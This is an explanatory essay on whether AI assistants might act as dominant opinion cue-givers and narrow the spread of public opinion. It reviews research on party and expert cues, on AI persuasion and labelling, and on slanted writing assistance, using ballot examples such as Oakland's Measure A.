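# Could AI assistants become dominant opinion cue-givers and make public views more alike?

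## What is an opinion cue, and what counts as homogenization?

An opinion cue is information about where a source stands on an issue, which a person can follow without judging the arguments. Parties, churches, newspapers, expert bodies and well-informed friends all supply cues, and voters rely on them because studying every issue takes more time than most people will spend. A source whose positions people adopt is a cue-giver. AI assistants, meaning general-purpose chatbots and writing aids such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, may be becoming cue-givers too. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text, and a handful of companies supply them to a very large public. If many people take their positions from the same few assistants, average opinion could shift in one direction or individual opinions could grow more alike,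 and either can happen without the other.

A local vote shows how a cue differs from an argument. In June 2026, people in and around Oakland, California, voted on Measure A, a proposal to renew a $48-a-year property tax for the local community colleges. Suppose one voter learns only that the League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan civic group, supports the measure, and she votes yes because she trusts the League. A second voter also votes yes, but only after reading the arguments on both sides. In the measure's favor, the tax is not new, tuition is far below what the state universities charge, and the money can go only to teaching and student services. Against it, the colleges' accreditor put them on probation in 2020 after years of mismanagement, and the district was still in a budget crisis in 2025.

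The two voters cast identical ballots, but different things would have changed their votes. The first would have voted no if the League had opposed Measure A, even if nothing about the colleges had changed. The second would have needed a new fact or a better argument. Following a cue can still be sensible. *Public opinion and heuristic processing of source cues*, a political science article, describes it as relying on simple rules of judgment, which may let inattentive citizens reach informed views with little effort.

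In practice, cues and arguments often arrive together. The details about Measure A come from an answer Claude gave the blogger Scott Alexander, who printed it in *Use AI This Election* (2026). That answer listed the League's support among the reasons for voting yes, so a reader who meant to weigh arguments also took in a cue.

### How an assistant can supply a cue

The plainest opinion cue is a stated verdict. For example, Claude gave several screens of arguments for and against Measure A, then ended its answer with "My weak lean: yes."

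A recommendation is more personal, since it depends on what the user wants. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes how Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first. She then asked for progressive voter guides and strategic options, and wondered how to help stop the Republican candidate for mayor. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city council member.

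An assistant that gives no verdict still has to choose which considerations to raise. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson went through his West Virginia ballot with ChatGPT, which said it shouldn't tell him how to vote and offered to compare the candidates on criteria he chose. On immigration, it gave him the sitting senator's record in some detail but almost nothing on her challenger, because it had found little published material. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select points that reinforce a voter's existing leaning, so that people leave "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." Strictly, a selection of facts is a cue only if the user infers a position from it. But the selection may affect the user's opinion about as much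 either way, and users can't discount a position they haven't noticed.

The fourth route is the user's own writing. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, had people write about social issues while an AI system suggested slanted completions for their sentences. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, the views people expressed moved toward the AI's position, both in the text and in a survey afterwards. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the work when a journal published it in 2026. The researchers slanted the completions deliberately, but *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with such tools, points out that any writing assistant has to choose some framings,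 examples or arguments over others.

Verdicts may be the least common of these routes. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, sorted about 249,000 political messages to chatbots by what the user wanted. Users asked for information or explanation in 64.7% of messages, help with writing in 13.0%, and work on a document, such as a summary or translation, in 11.8%. They stated or argued an opinion in 9.4%. The conversations come from public collections made between 2023 and 2025, which do not represent all users, and the scheme has no category for asking the assistant's own view. Still, the figures suggest that people mostly encounter an assistant's choice of facts and wording.

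A developer can block some of the ways a chatbot might give opinion cues. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot during California's November 2024 election that was designed to provide official information from the state's voter guide. Such a chatbot has little room to give its own verdict, but it still selects which passages to show the voter.

### Mean shift, spread and party gap

Three numbers can be used to describe what a shared source might do to a population's opinions. The mean shift is the change in a group's average opinion. Spread is how far apart individual opinions are, usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. The party gap is the distance between the average opinions of two parties' supporters.

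Take ten people who rate their support for some policy from 0 to 10, five from party A and five from party B.

| What happens | Party A | Party B | Mean | Spread | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Everyone moves up two points | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Each party bunches around its own average | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 3 |
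| The parties mix | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 8 | 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 | 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5, 8 | 6.25 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| The parties move one point apart | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 5 |

When everyone moves up two points, support for the policy rises considerably, but people don't agree with each other any more than before. A pollster would see a large effect in the average but none in the spread. When the parties mix, the ten scores stay the same but belong to different people, so the party gap falls from 3 to 1 while the overall distribution of opinion doesn't change.

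Homogenization is a fall in the spread of opinions caused by a shared influence, whichever way the average moves. The case where everyone moves halfway to 8 is the standard form of the worry about assistants, in which one source pulls everyone toward one position by the same proportion. People who start furthest from 8 move the most, which is why the spread halves. The definition includes the cause because spread can also fall without anyone changing their opinion, as when the most extreme members of a survey panel drop out.

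### Which opinions, and where they appear

Attitudes on issues, such as support for Measure A, are separate from value priorities, such as how much a person cares about helping others compared with keeping government small. Alexander told Claude about his value priorities, describing himself as wary of government overreach but keen to help people where that works, and got back advice on an issue. Two people with identical priorities can vote differently because they disagree about whether the colleges have reformed. If an assistant settled that factual dispute for both of them, it would bring their votes together without changing their values. People can also come to rank their values more alike and still disagree about a particular tax.

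The opinions people put into text can also differ from the opinions they hold. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then drafted a second paragraph from each writer's rating, notes or text, which the writer could edit freely. Writers changed the draft only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases preferred it to their own paragraph. Separate readers, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, judged the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. The readers also judged these writers more alike, with ratings varying less between writers on 22 of 29 measures.

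Paragraphs can become both more extreme and more alike, because they can take opposite sides more sharply while sharing the same confident tone. This can happen without any writer changing their mind. Letters to a newspaper could grow more uniform while a survey of the same people found their opinions as varied as ever. But the autocomplete experiments give some reason to expect that people's opinions will sometimes shift with their writing, because the slant in the text carried over into participants' later survey answers.

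### When a cue-giver is dominant

The phrase "dominant cue giver" goes back at least to a conference paper, *Dominant Cue Givers and Voting on Ballot Propositions* (2005), about Utah's 2004 vote on a constitutional amendment to define marriage as between a man and a woman. *Cuegiving and Voter Behavior on Ballot Propositions*, a manuscript on the same vote, defines the phrase formally. In its model, the effect of a cue on a group of voters is the chance that they notice it multiplied by the credibility they give it. A dominant cue-giver affects voters across the whole spectrum, while a proximal one affects only voters close to its own position.

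The two candidates for governor were proximal, meaning that their cues mattered to their own parties' voters and hardly at all to the other side. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which had declared its support for measures of this kind, was dominant. Among Mormons, estimated support for the amendment was 79.1% for voters who thought the Church favored it and 69.8% for the rest. Among non-Mormons, the figures were 27.0% and 46.6%. The gap between Mormons and non-Mormons was therefore about 23 points among voters who had missed the cue and 52 points among those who had picked it up. These figures come from an exit poll, not an experiment, so voters who knew the Church's position may have differed from the rest in ways that the controls for party, education and income miss.

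In the model, the cue gives voters information about what the measure would do. As the cue becomes more effective, voters' estimates of the measure's effects converge, and each voter can better judge whether they like it. As a result, voters can agree more about its effects while disagreeing more about how to vote.

A source can therefore be dominant in the Utah sense and still make public opinion more divided. It makes opinions more alike only if people on different sides adopt its position. An assistant could do that on a large scale only if many people consult it, they give weight to what it says, its answers are similar across users and products, and rival sources do not cancel its influence. The questions that follow test these four conditions.

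Consultation comes first because a cue has no effect if nobody notices it. In the Utah poll, 67% of voters said they did not know where the Salt Lake Tribune, one of the state's two main newspapers, stood on the amendment, and 28% said the same of the Church. The effect also depends on who consults the assistant. If only the five supporters of party B in the table asked an assistant and moved halfway to 8, the party gap would grow from 3 to 4 and the overall spread would rise from 2.1 to 2.3.

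Weight is how far a user moves toward the assistant's position after consulting it, as a fraction of the initial distance between them. Alexander wrote that if he were short of time he would trust Claude's endorsement over those of newspapers or advocacy groups, which is a lot of weight. But he spent two hours on his ballot, and Claude's first choice matched his vote in only five of ten races he found difficult. He is one enthusiastic user, and we can't tell from the matches whether Claude changed his mind or he already held the same view.

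An assistant may not give everyone similar answers, because it can tailor them to the person asking. When Alexander told Claude to ignore his politics when recommending candidates, four of its choices changed. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), an experiment with 1,000 participants, found that people consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions and rated them as more trustworthy and competent. Suppose party A's supporters hear an answer of 2, party B's supporters hear 8, and everyone moves halfway toward the answer they hear. Opinions within each party become more alike, but the gap between the parties widens from 3 to 4.5. Rival products with opposite leanings could have the same effect if each party favored the product that leaned its way. There is some evidence that products are alike, at least in writing.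 Röttger and colleagues tested three models and found no measure on which two of them significantly shifted readers' impressions in opposite directions.

Competing sources can cancel whatever effect a cue still has. In Utah, the candidates for governor took opposite sides, and their cues cancelled out among independent voters. An assistant competes in the same way with parties, news outlets and friends. Sometimes it only passes on a cue from one of these other sources. If Claude tells a voter that the League of Women Voters supports Measure A, and the voter votes yes because they trust the League, they are following the League and would have voted the same way after reading about the endorsement in a newspaper.

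## When do people follow a trusted source instead of weighing arguments?

People are most willing to adopt a source's position when they think it knows the subject and shares their goals, and when they know little about the policy themselves. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on parties and politicians. Researchers disagree about whether a trusted source can make people ignore arguments altogether. If it can, a trusted AI assistant could change people's opinions regardless of the reasons it gave. Otherwise, the quality of those reasons and the arguments people heard elsewhere would still limit its influence.

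### Receiving a message and accepting it

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) describes how people form opinions in steps. They first have to receive a message, which means coming across it and understanding it. People who follow politics closely receive more. They then accept or resist the message. People resist messages that clash with their values or party loyalties, but only if they notice the clash, and they often need a cue to notice it. A Republican may see nothing wrong with a paragraph on bank regulation until she learns that a Democratic senator wrote it. The messages people accept add to their stock of "considerations", Zaller's word for reasons to lean one way or the other. When a pollster asks for their opinion, they answer with something like the average of the considerations that come to mind most easily, which are often recent ones.

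The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they then accept it, much as in the Utah model of cue-giving. Suppose people who follow politics a little, moderately and closely have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of receiving a message, and a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of accepting it if they do. Their chances of changing their minds are then 9%, 25% and 9%. The middle group is the most likely to change its views because the least attentive people rarely receive the message and the most attentive rarely accept it.

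Someone who asks an assistant about a ballot measure, however, will almost certainly receive the answer. With reception at 100%, the chance that someone in the least attentive group changes their mind rises from 9% to 90%. These numbers are invented, and no real message persuades nine people in ten, but the increase follows from the model. An answer without a party label also gives users less warning that it might conflict with their loyalties.

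The sampling step is a reason for caution about experiments, since a cue read a minute ago may change someone's answer only because it is fresh in their mind. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, point out that perhaps hundreds of survey experiments have shown party cues influencing opinions, but few researchers have checked whether the influence lasts.

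### When trust makes sense

Zaller's model explains how a source influences people, but not whether they are wise to follow it. Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins address that question in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998). They told Newswise (1998) that people can make a reasoned choice without full information because such a choice "requires the ability to predict the consequences of actions." Advice can supply that ability. In their theory, a listener follows a speaker whom she believes to be knowledgeable and to share her interests. Anything that keeps the speaker honest, such as a penalty for lying or a good chance that somebody will check, can substitute for shared interests. In each case the listener relies on her beliefs about the speaker, so she benefits only if they are correct.

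A small calculation shows why knowledge and shared interests are both needed. Suppose a voter thinks a measure is equally likely to help or hurt her, and then a group endorses it. Let k be the probability that the group knows what the measure would do, and c the probability that its interests match hers. Assume that the group picks a side at random when it doesn't know, and backs whatever would hurt her when its interests are opposed to hers. After the endorsement, the probability that the measure helps her is kc + (1 − k)/2. If k is 0.8 and c is 0.9, this is 82%. If c is 0.5, it stays at 50%, however expert the group is. If c is 0.1, it falls to 18%, so a known opponent's endorsement is as useful to her as an ally's, as long as she votes the other way.

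In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated ballot initiatives about insurance reform. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters on what they knew about the initiatives and whether they knew the insurance industry's position. Badly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted much like well-informed ones, while those who didn't know it voted differently. The industry was a useful cue-giver even for people who disliked it.

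This influential result rests on a comparison of voters who happened to know different things, and the measure of knowledge has problems. The blogger jbroad reanalyzed the original data for the article's 25th anniversary and found that the scale gave higher knowledge scores to people who skipped questions. If so, some of the "well-informed" voters may have known very little, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were. jbroad also objected that the questions didn't cover the kind of knowledge a voter would need to choose well.

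### Thinking hard and thinking little

In psychologists' dual-process theories, people who are willing and able to think about a message judge it by its arguments, while others rely on simpler signals such as who is speaking. The standard demonstration is a 1981 experiment by Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman. Students heard a case for requiring every final-year student to pass a comprehensive exam. When the exam was due to start the next year, strong arguments persuaded them and weak ones didn't, and the source made little difference. When it was ten years off, they paid more attention to whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high school class.

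These theories suggest that political cues should work best on people who don't care much about the issue and aren't thinking hard about it. But the theories also allow a source to affect how people interpret the arguments, especially ambiguous ones, so someone could think carefully and still end up agreeing with the source.

### Party labels against policy content

The most striking evidence of this comes from four studies in *Party Over Policy*, by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen. In the first, 79 students with strong party ties each read a made-up newspaper article about a welfare plan. One version of the plan was more generous than any real program, paying a family with one child almost $800 a month, with full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. The other was harsher than any real program, paying $250 a month with a lifetime limit of 18 months. The article reported either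 that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse.

On a seven-point scale, liberals rated the plan 5.46 when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives rated it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when Republicans opposed it. Whether the plan was generous or harsh did not significantly affect the gap between liberals and conservatives. When Democrats backed the generous plan, liberals rated it 2.8 points higher than conservatives did, and when Republicans backed it, conservatives rated it 2.4 points higher than liberals did. The party cue therefore determined which side favored the plan, but it did not make the two sides' views more alike.

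The students could tell the plans apart. In the second study, liberals who saw no party labels preferred the generous plan, 4.75 to 3.31. Other liberals, who read that Republicans supported the generous plan or that Democrats supported the harsh one, preferred the harsh plan, 5.00 to 3.20.

Laziness doesn't explain these results very well. In the third study, conservatives who saw party labels said they had read the article as closely as those who didn't, and they remembered about as many details (9.8 versus 10.1). In the fourth, liberals read about a job-training program. When the article had no party label, 76% wrote an editorial in favor of the program. When it said that Democrats opposed the program, 71% wrote one against it. Those who saw the label also thought of the program differently, writing relatively more about stringent features, such as menial work, and less about generous ones,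 such as good wages. Their more negative thoughts accounted for nearly half of the label's effect.

Cohen's participants also denied that their party had influenced them. In the first study, they rated how much the views of the typical Democrat or Republican had influenced their opinion at 3.25 out of 7, and how much the details of the proposal had at 5.71. Studies that ask users whether an assistant's answer swayed them may therefore miss some of its influence.

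The samples were small, though, and Cohen chose students who felt strongly about both party and welfare. The articles also quoted politicians giving reasons, which may have caused some of the effect. Cohen checked this with 29 more liberals, who saw only percentages, without the politicians' reasons. Their support for the generous plan still fell from 5.20 to 4.07 when they learned Democrats opposed it.

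Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, later ran a test with a real politician. Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues during his 2016 campaign, so they could truthfully attribute either one to him. They told some of their 1,300 respondents about a position Trump had taken before asking for their own view, and asked others without mentioning Trump. In an example from *Does political party trump ideology?*, a news release from the researchers' university, BYU, people heard that Trump favored a minimum wage above $10 an hour and then said whether they did too. Many people moved toward whichever position they heard was his. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics moved most, even when the position was liberal.

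A liberal cue from Trump moved Republicans toward positions Democrats already tended to hold, and a conservative cue moved them away, so the same source could narrow or widen the gap between the parties.

### Leaders and voters outside the laboratory

People who agree with a politician may have adopted the politician's view or chosen a politician who already shared theirs. Gabriel Lenz tried to separate these in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) using surveys that interviewed the same people several times during a campaign. In the 2000 US presidential race, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. If voters were choosing based on this issue, those who learned the candidates' positions should have shifted toward the candidate they agreed with. Lenz found little sign of this. Mostly they kept their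 candidate and changed their opinion to match.

The order of events supports Lenz's reading, but it can't show why people changed their views. Candidates give reasons along with their positions, so a Gore supporter who came to oppose the investment plan might have deferred to Gore or been convinced by his argument. Broockman and Butler (2017) raise this objection in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*. To address it, they persuaded eight Democratic state legislators in the Midwest to let them randomize letters to constituents.

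In the first experiment, Broockman and Butler surveyed 1,210 voters in one legislator's district, dropped those who already agreed with him on all four issues they asked about, and randomly chose half of the rest to receive a letter. A week later they reached 395 people again. Those who had received a letter were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with the legislator on the issue it discussed.

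The second experiment involved the other seven legislators and 17 issues, including the minimum wage, marijuana and school vouchers. Some constituents received a letter that took no position on any issue. Others received a letter that stated the legislator's position with hardly any justification, and a third group received one that added several sentences of argument. On a scale from 0 (disagrees with the legislator) to 1 (agrees), the letter with little justification moved opinion by 0.039 and the letter with more argument moved it by 0.022. The difference could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that the arguments helped. Constituents who had disagreed with the position didn't think less of the legislator afterwards.

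These effects are small, but a single letter is a small intervention, and only about 60% of the people asked remembered getting one. Few people may have read the longer arguments, either. Broockman and Butler regard that as consistent with their view, since people who skipped the arguments would have changed their minds without them. But it also means we can't tell from the experiment how well arguments work on people who do read them.

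Broockman and Butler also reported the spread of opinions, which hardly any studies of cues do. The standard deviation was 0.81 among people whose letter took no position and 0.84 in both other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average opinion moved, but people did not become more alike. The sample left out anyone who already agreed with the legislator, so the spread across a whole district might have changed differently.

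Denmark provides a much larger case. In 2010 and 2011, after the financial crisis, major Danish parties, including the prime minister's, suddenly came out for a 50% cut in a widely used unemployment insurance program, and later for abolishing a popular early retirement program. Slothuus and Bisgaard had already begun a five-wave survey in the hope that parties would change position (*How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, 2021). On both issues, supporters of the parties that did so moved by around 15 percentage points compared with similar people whose party had not changed. In one case the interviews were less than two months apart. Many people went from opposing the cuts to supporting them.

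*Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* (Nemčok, Wass and Vesa) likewise found that voters' preferences in Finland shifted with welfare reforms their parties had started.

The Danish effect lasted, so it is hard to attribute to a cue being fresh in mind. It was also similar across groups of supporters within a party, which suggests that they moved together rather than converging on the party line. A party's average opinion could therefore shift a long way with little change in the spread of opinion within it. The gap between parties would have widened wherever their supporters had previously agreed. But as with Lenz's surveys, the parties were also arguing for their new positions, and nobody can separate the effect of those arguments from the effect of the cue after the fact.

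Slothuus has suggested that party cues can keep the public from dividing when the parties agree. In Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow*, a university news article, he credits broad agreement between Danish parties with helping to prevent a divide over coronavirus measures like the one in the United States. This is his interpretation, and the two countries differ in many other ways. An experiment that Adam Berinsky reported in 2009 is consistent with it. In the experiment, 4,019 American adults read about a possible military intervention in South Korea, and support was between 12% and 22% higher when both parties backed the intervention than when both opposed it.

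### Evidence that arguments still count

Berinsky also varied the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties. These changed support by 5% to 12%, less than party cues did. John Bullock's 2011 article, *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, reports two experiments in which people learned both what a policy would do and where each party stood. Their opinions depended at least as much on the policy as on the parties, and party cues didn't stop them from thinking about the policy.

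Bullock's result is hard to reconcile with Cohen's, because Cohen's students were also given the details of the policy, and the two plans were very different. The most likely explanation is that Cohen selected committed partisans, who have the strongest reason to treat their party's judgment as their own. His sample was also small, so chance may have exaggerated the result. Bullock argued that voters use policy information when they have it, but that they rarely have much.

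A larger experiment tested whether a leader's cue makes people ignore arguments on the other side. *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023) covered 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. According to MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), the participants were more than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden in 2020. On each issue, they saw their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both, or neither. For instance, some Trump voters read that the CIA had concluded that waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump supported waterboarding.

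Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that the message moved people by a similar amount whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed with it. This held across issues and demographic groups, and Brailey and Kelly confirmed it when they reran the analysis in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's position alone lowers agreement with the message by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and the message alone raises it by 0.3. The finding implies that people who saw both would end up about 0.2 points lower. If loyalty made them ignore the message, they would end up 0.5 points lower.

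People can follow a cue and respond to an argument at the same time. In the illustration, they still end up closer to their leader's position than they would have with no information, so someone who measured only their final opinions would wrongly conclude that the argument had failed. However, the experiment presented the leaders' positions without the supporting arguments that friendly media would normally provide, and other messages might have been more or less persuasive.

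I suspect much of the remaining disagreement comes down to whether people read the arguments.

People who ask an assistant for the case for and against a measure will probably read at least some of the arguments, because they asked for them. This makes them more like survey participants, who are given a paragraph to read, than constituents, who can throw a letter away without reading it.

NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes an experiment by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London. Participants relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy, but encouraging them to think harder had no measurable effect. An assistant that explained policies clearly might therefore make people less reliant on party cues, though its choice of facts could also influence their views.

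### Experts and interest groups

An assistant is more like an expert panel or a civic group than a political party. Cohen explained his results by group identity. He argued that students assumed people in their own party shared their values, so they inferred what a policy stood for from the party's judgment of it. Few users share a group identity with their assistant. Lupia and McCubbins's account fits assistants better because it requires only that users think the source knows a lot and isn't working against them.

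There is less research on cues of this kind. In a 2016 study, Christopher Johnston and Andrew Ballard found that Americans moved somewhat toward economists' views after learning that economists largely agreed. They moved more on technical questions than on ones with strong symbolic meaning.

A clearer example comes from medicine, though it concerns a health decision and not a political opinion. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed 9,650 doctors in the Czech Republic and found that 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, while the public most often guessed 50%. They gave the true figure to a randomly chosen group within a sample of 2,101 people. Vaccination in that group was about four percentage points higher, and the difference persisted over nine months of follow-up. Everyone in the group heard the same number whatever their politics, and a shared source could pull people toward one position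 in the same way.

People can often infer something about a policy from an interest group's position on it. If they hear that Greenpeace opposes a policy, for example, they can guess that it would harm the environment. But *How interest groups influence public opinion* notes that earlier work, including Lupia's on insurance, didn't separate the effect of the group from the effect of its argument, and concludes that the arguments matter more. This may reassure people who worry that assistants will sway opinion just by taking a position, but it is less reassuring about assistants that supply arguments.

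### What predicts cue-following

The best-supported answer is that people follow a source when they trust it. People who approved of Trump followed him more readily, and the students Cohen studied moved toward their own party and away from the other. Neither comparison shows that trust itself causes the effect, because people who trust a politician differ from others in many ways. *Can Leaders Persuade?* comes closer to isolating the role of trust. Participants heard speeches for and against immigrants by both Trump and Barack Obama, and an actor recorded the same words for comparison. With the words held constant, the presidents changed people's beliefs when they said something unexpected and the listener considered them reliable.

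Cohen had found something similar, without predicting it. Students rated a plan higher when it went against its supporters' reputation, as when Republicans backed generous welfare. A position that doesn't suit the speaker is harder to dismiss as self-interest. By the same logic, people have less reason to discount what a source says when it has no known leaning.

The evidence on knowledge is mixed, partly because "knowledge" can mean general political knowledge or information about a specific policy. People with more general political knowledge were less likely to follow Trump in Barber and Pope's survey. But Cohen found no difference between students who said they knew a lot about welfare and those who said they knew little, and Slothuus and Bisgaard found only small differences within parties. Zaller's model predicts mixed results, because attentive people receive more cues but also resist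 more of them. Information about the specific policy is a better predictor. Bullock's and McKay's experiments both show that people use it when they get it.

Low stakes predict cue-following much less well than dual-process theory suggests. Danish voters followed their parties on benefits that many of them might one day need. In *Party over pocketbook*, Slothuus and Bisgaard studied people with a personal stake in a policy and found that party cues had at least as strong an effect as in earlier work, though the cues did not lead people to go against their own interests. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* similarly reports that people who care about an issue respond less to cues that go against their side's position and more to cues that fit it. High stakes seem to limit which positions people will accept from a source more than they reduce cue-following overall.

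Cues plausibly have more influence on unfamiliar issues, but few experiments compare familiar and unfamiliar issues directly. Cohen expected cues to have little effect on questions such as abortion, where most people already know what is at stake, but didn't test this. Opinion on the Danish programs moved by 15 points even though the programs were familiar and popular. The case for unfamiliarity as a predictor rests mainly on the evidence about policy information, which people tend to have less of when an issue is new to them.

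In the Utah exit poll, cues from the two candidates for governor cancelled each other out among independents. Rival cues can have the opposite effect on committed partisans. In 2013 experiments on oil drilling and immigration, James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus varied how far apart the parties appeared to be. When the parties looked sharply divided, people followed their own party more, gave less weight to the substance and felt more confident in their opinions. An assistant would probably have the most influence on local questions like Measure A, where many voters don't know of any party position, and the least on national issues that the parties already fight over.

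## Do people treat an assistant as a source to follow?

People treat an assistant as a source to follow to some extent, but most of the evidence suggests that they respond more to what it says than to the fact that it is an AI. People usually move about as far toward a political message when they believe an AI wrote it as when they believe a human expert did. An assistant loses some influence when users hear that it leans against their party. In a few experiments, mostly on moral dilemmas and news headlines, people followed an AI's verdict even when it came without reasons.

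Suppose a voter reads Claude's case for Measure A, sees the weak lean toward yes at the end, and becomes more supportive of the tax. She may have found the point about low tuition convincing, or she may have decided that Claude probably knows best. Her change of mind would look the same in both cases. Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same text but telling some readers that an AI wrote it and others that a person did. They can also keep the name and remove the reasons, to see whether a plain "yes" is as persuasive.

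### The same words under different names

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had a ChatGPT model write messages in favor of four policies, on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the legal liability of social media platforms. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose 1.04 points less in the group that saw the AI label than in the group that saw the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The results therefore rule out a large loss of persuasiveness from the AI label, but not a small one. Older participants reacted worse to the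 AI label, by about three points.

The matching effects of the two labels don't show on their own that readers ignored the source. Both labels named an expert, so people who defer to experts of any kind would have moved equally far under either. The unlabeled message is better evidence, because it moved people just as much without naming an expert. Still, some of those readers guessed who wrote it, with 39% thinking it was a human and 31% an AI. The researchers also picked policies that few people had firm views on, so that the messages could shift opinions.

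An AI label can lower people's opinion of a text without changing what they conclude from it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were less interested in learning more about the policy, but their support for it did not differ significantly. The sample was drawn from random addresses, so it represents the public better than the volunteer panels most such experiments use. However, everyone read an article, so it is hard to tell how much the article persuaded people, and therefore how much the label could have reduced that effect. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people likewise trusted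 comments more when the label named a human author, and the labels biased their judgments of the reasoning, with heavy AI users also affected.

Evidence from conversations is more mixed than evidence from single messages. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Whether people thought they were talking to an AI or an expert made no significant difference. Boissin and colleagues attribute the drop to the facts and evidence in the replies.

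*Artificial Influence?* reports a similar experiment with 1,690 Americans, who all talked to ChatGPT but thought they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or another survey-taker who disagreed with them. People became less certain of their false beliefs in every group. Their certainty fell more when they thought they were talking to an expert than when they thought they were talking to another survey-taker, but thinking they were talking to ChatGPT had no detectable extra effect. Natasha Goel, one of the researchers, concludes in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (2025) that the content may matter more than who seems to deliver it. She adds that AI messages could become less persuasive if public trust in AI declines.

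People may already be less swayed by a source when they know it is an AI. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), confidence in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points when people knew they were debating an AI and by about 13 when they believed it was a person. The researchers had expected people to be more open with a machine, because it might seem neutral and they needn't fear embarrassment in front of it. The supposed person was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, not an expert. Participants rated the AI as less neutral, and in a statistical model this accounted for about 3.9 of the 5.9 points between the groups.

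Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Boissin's because health matters more to people personally and because attitudes toward chatbots may have worsened between the two studies. There are also reasons to doubt the size of the gap. The researchers dropped 87 participants who suspected that their human partner wasn't human, which removed skeptics from only one side of the comparison. Participants also rated neutrality after the debate, so they may have called their partner neutral because they had come to agree with it.

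### Telling people that the assistant is biased

A more direct test of the source's role is to damage its reputation and measure how much influence it keeps. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, did this with 2,144 Americans who held beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT, which was told to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

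Before the conversation, one group saw no warning. Another read that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to balance them. Two more groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed, and one of these also read about Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. DiGiuseppe and Robison used true statements in these warnings. For instance, Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

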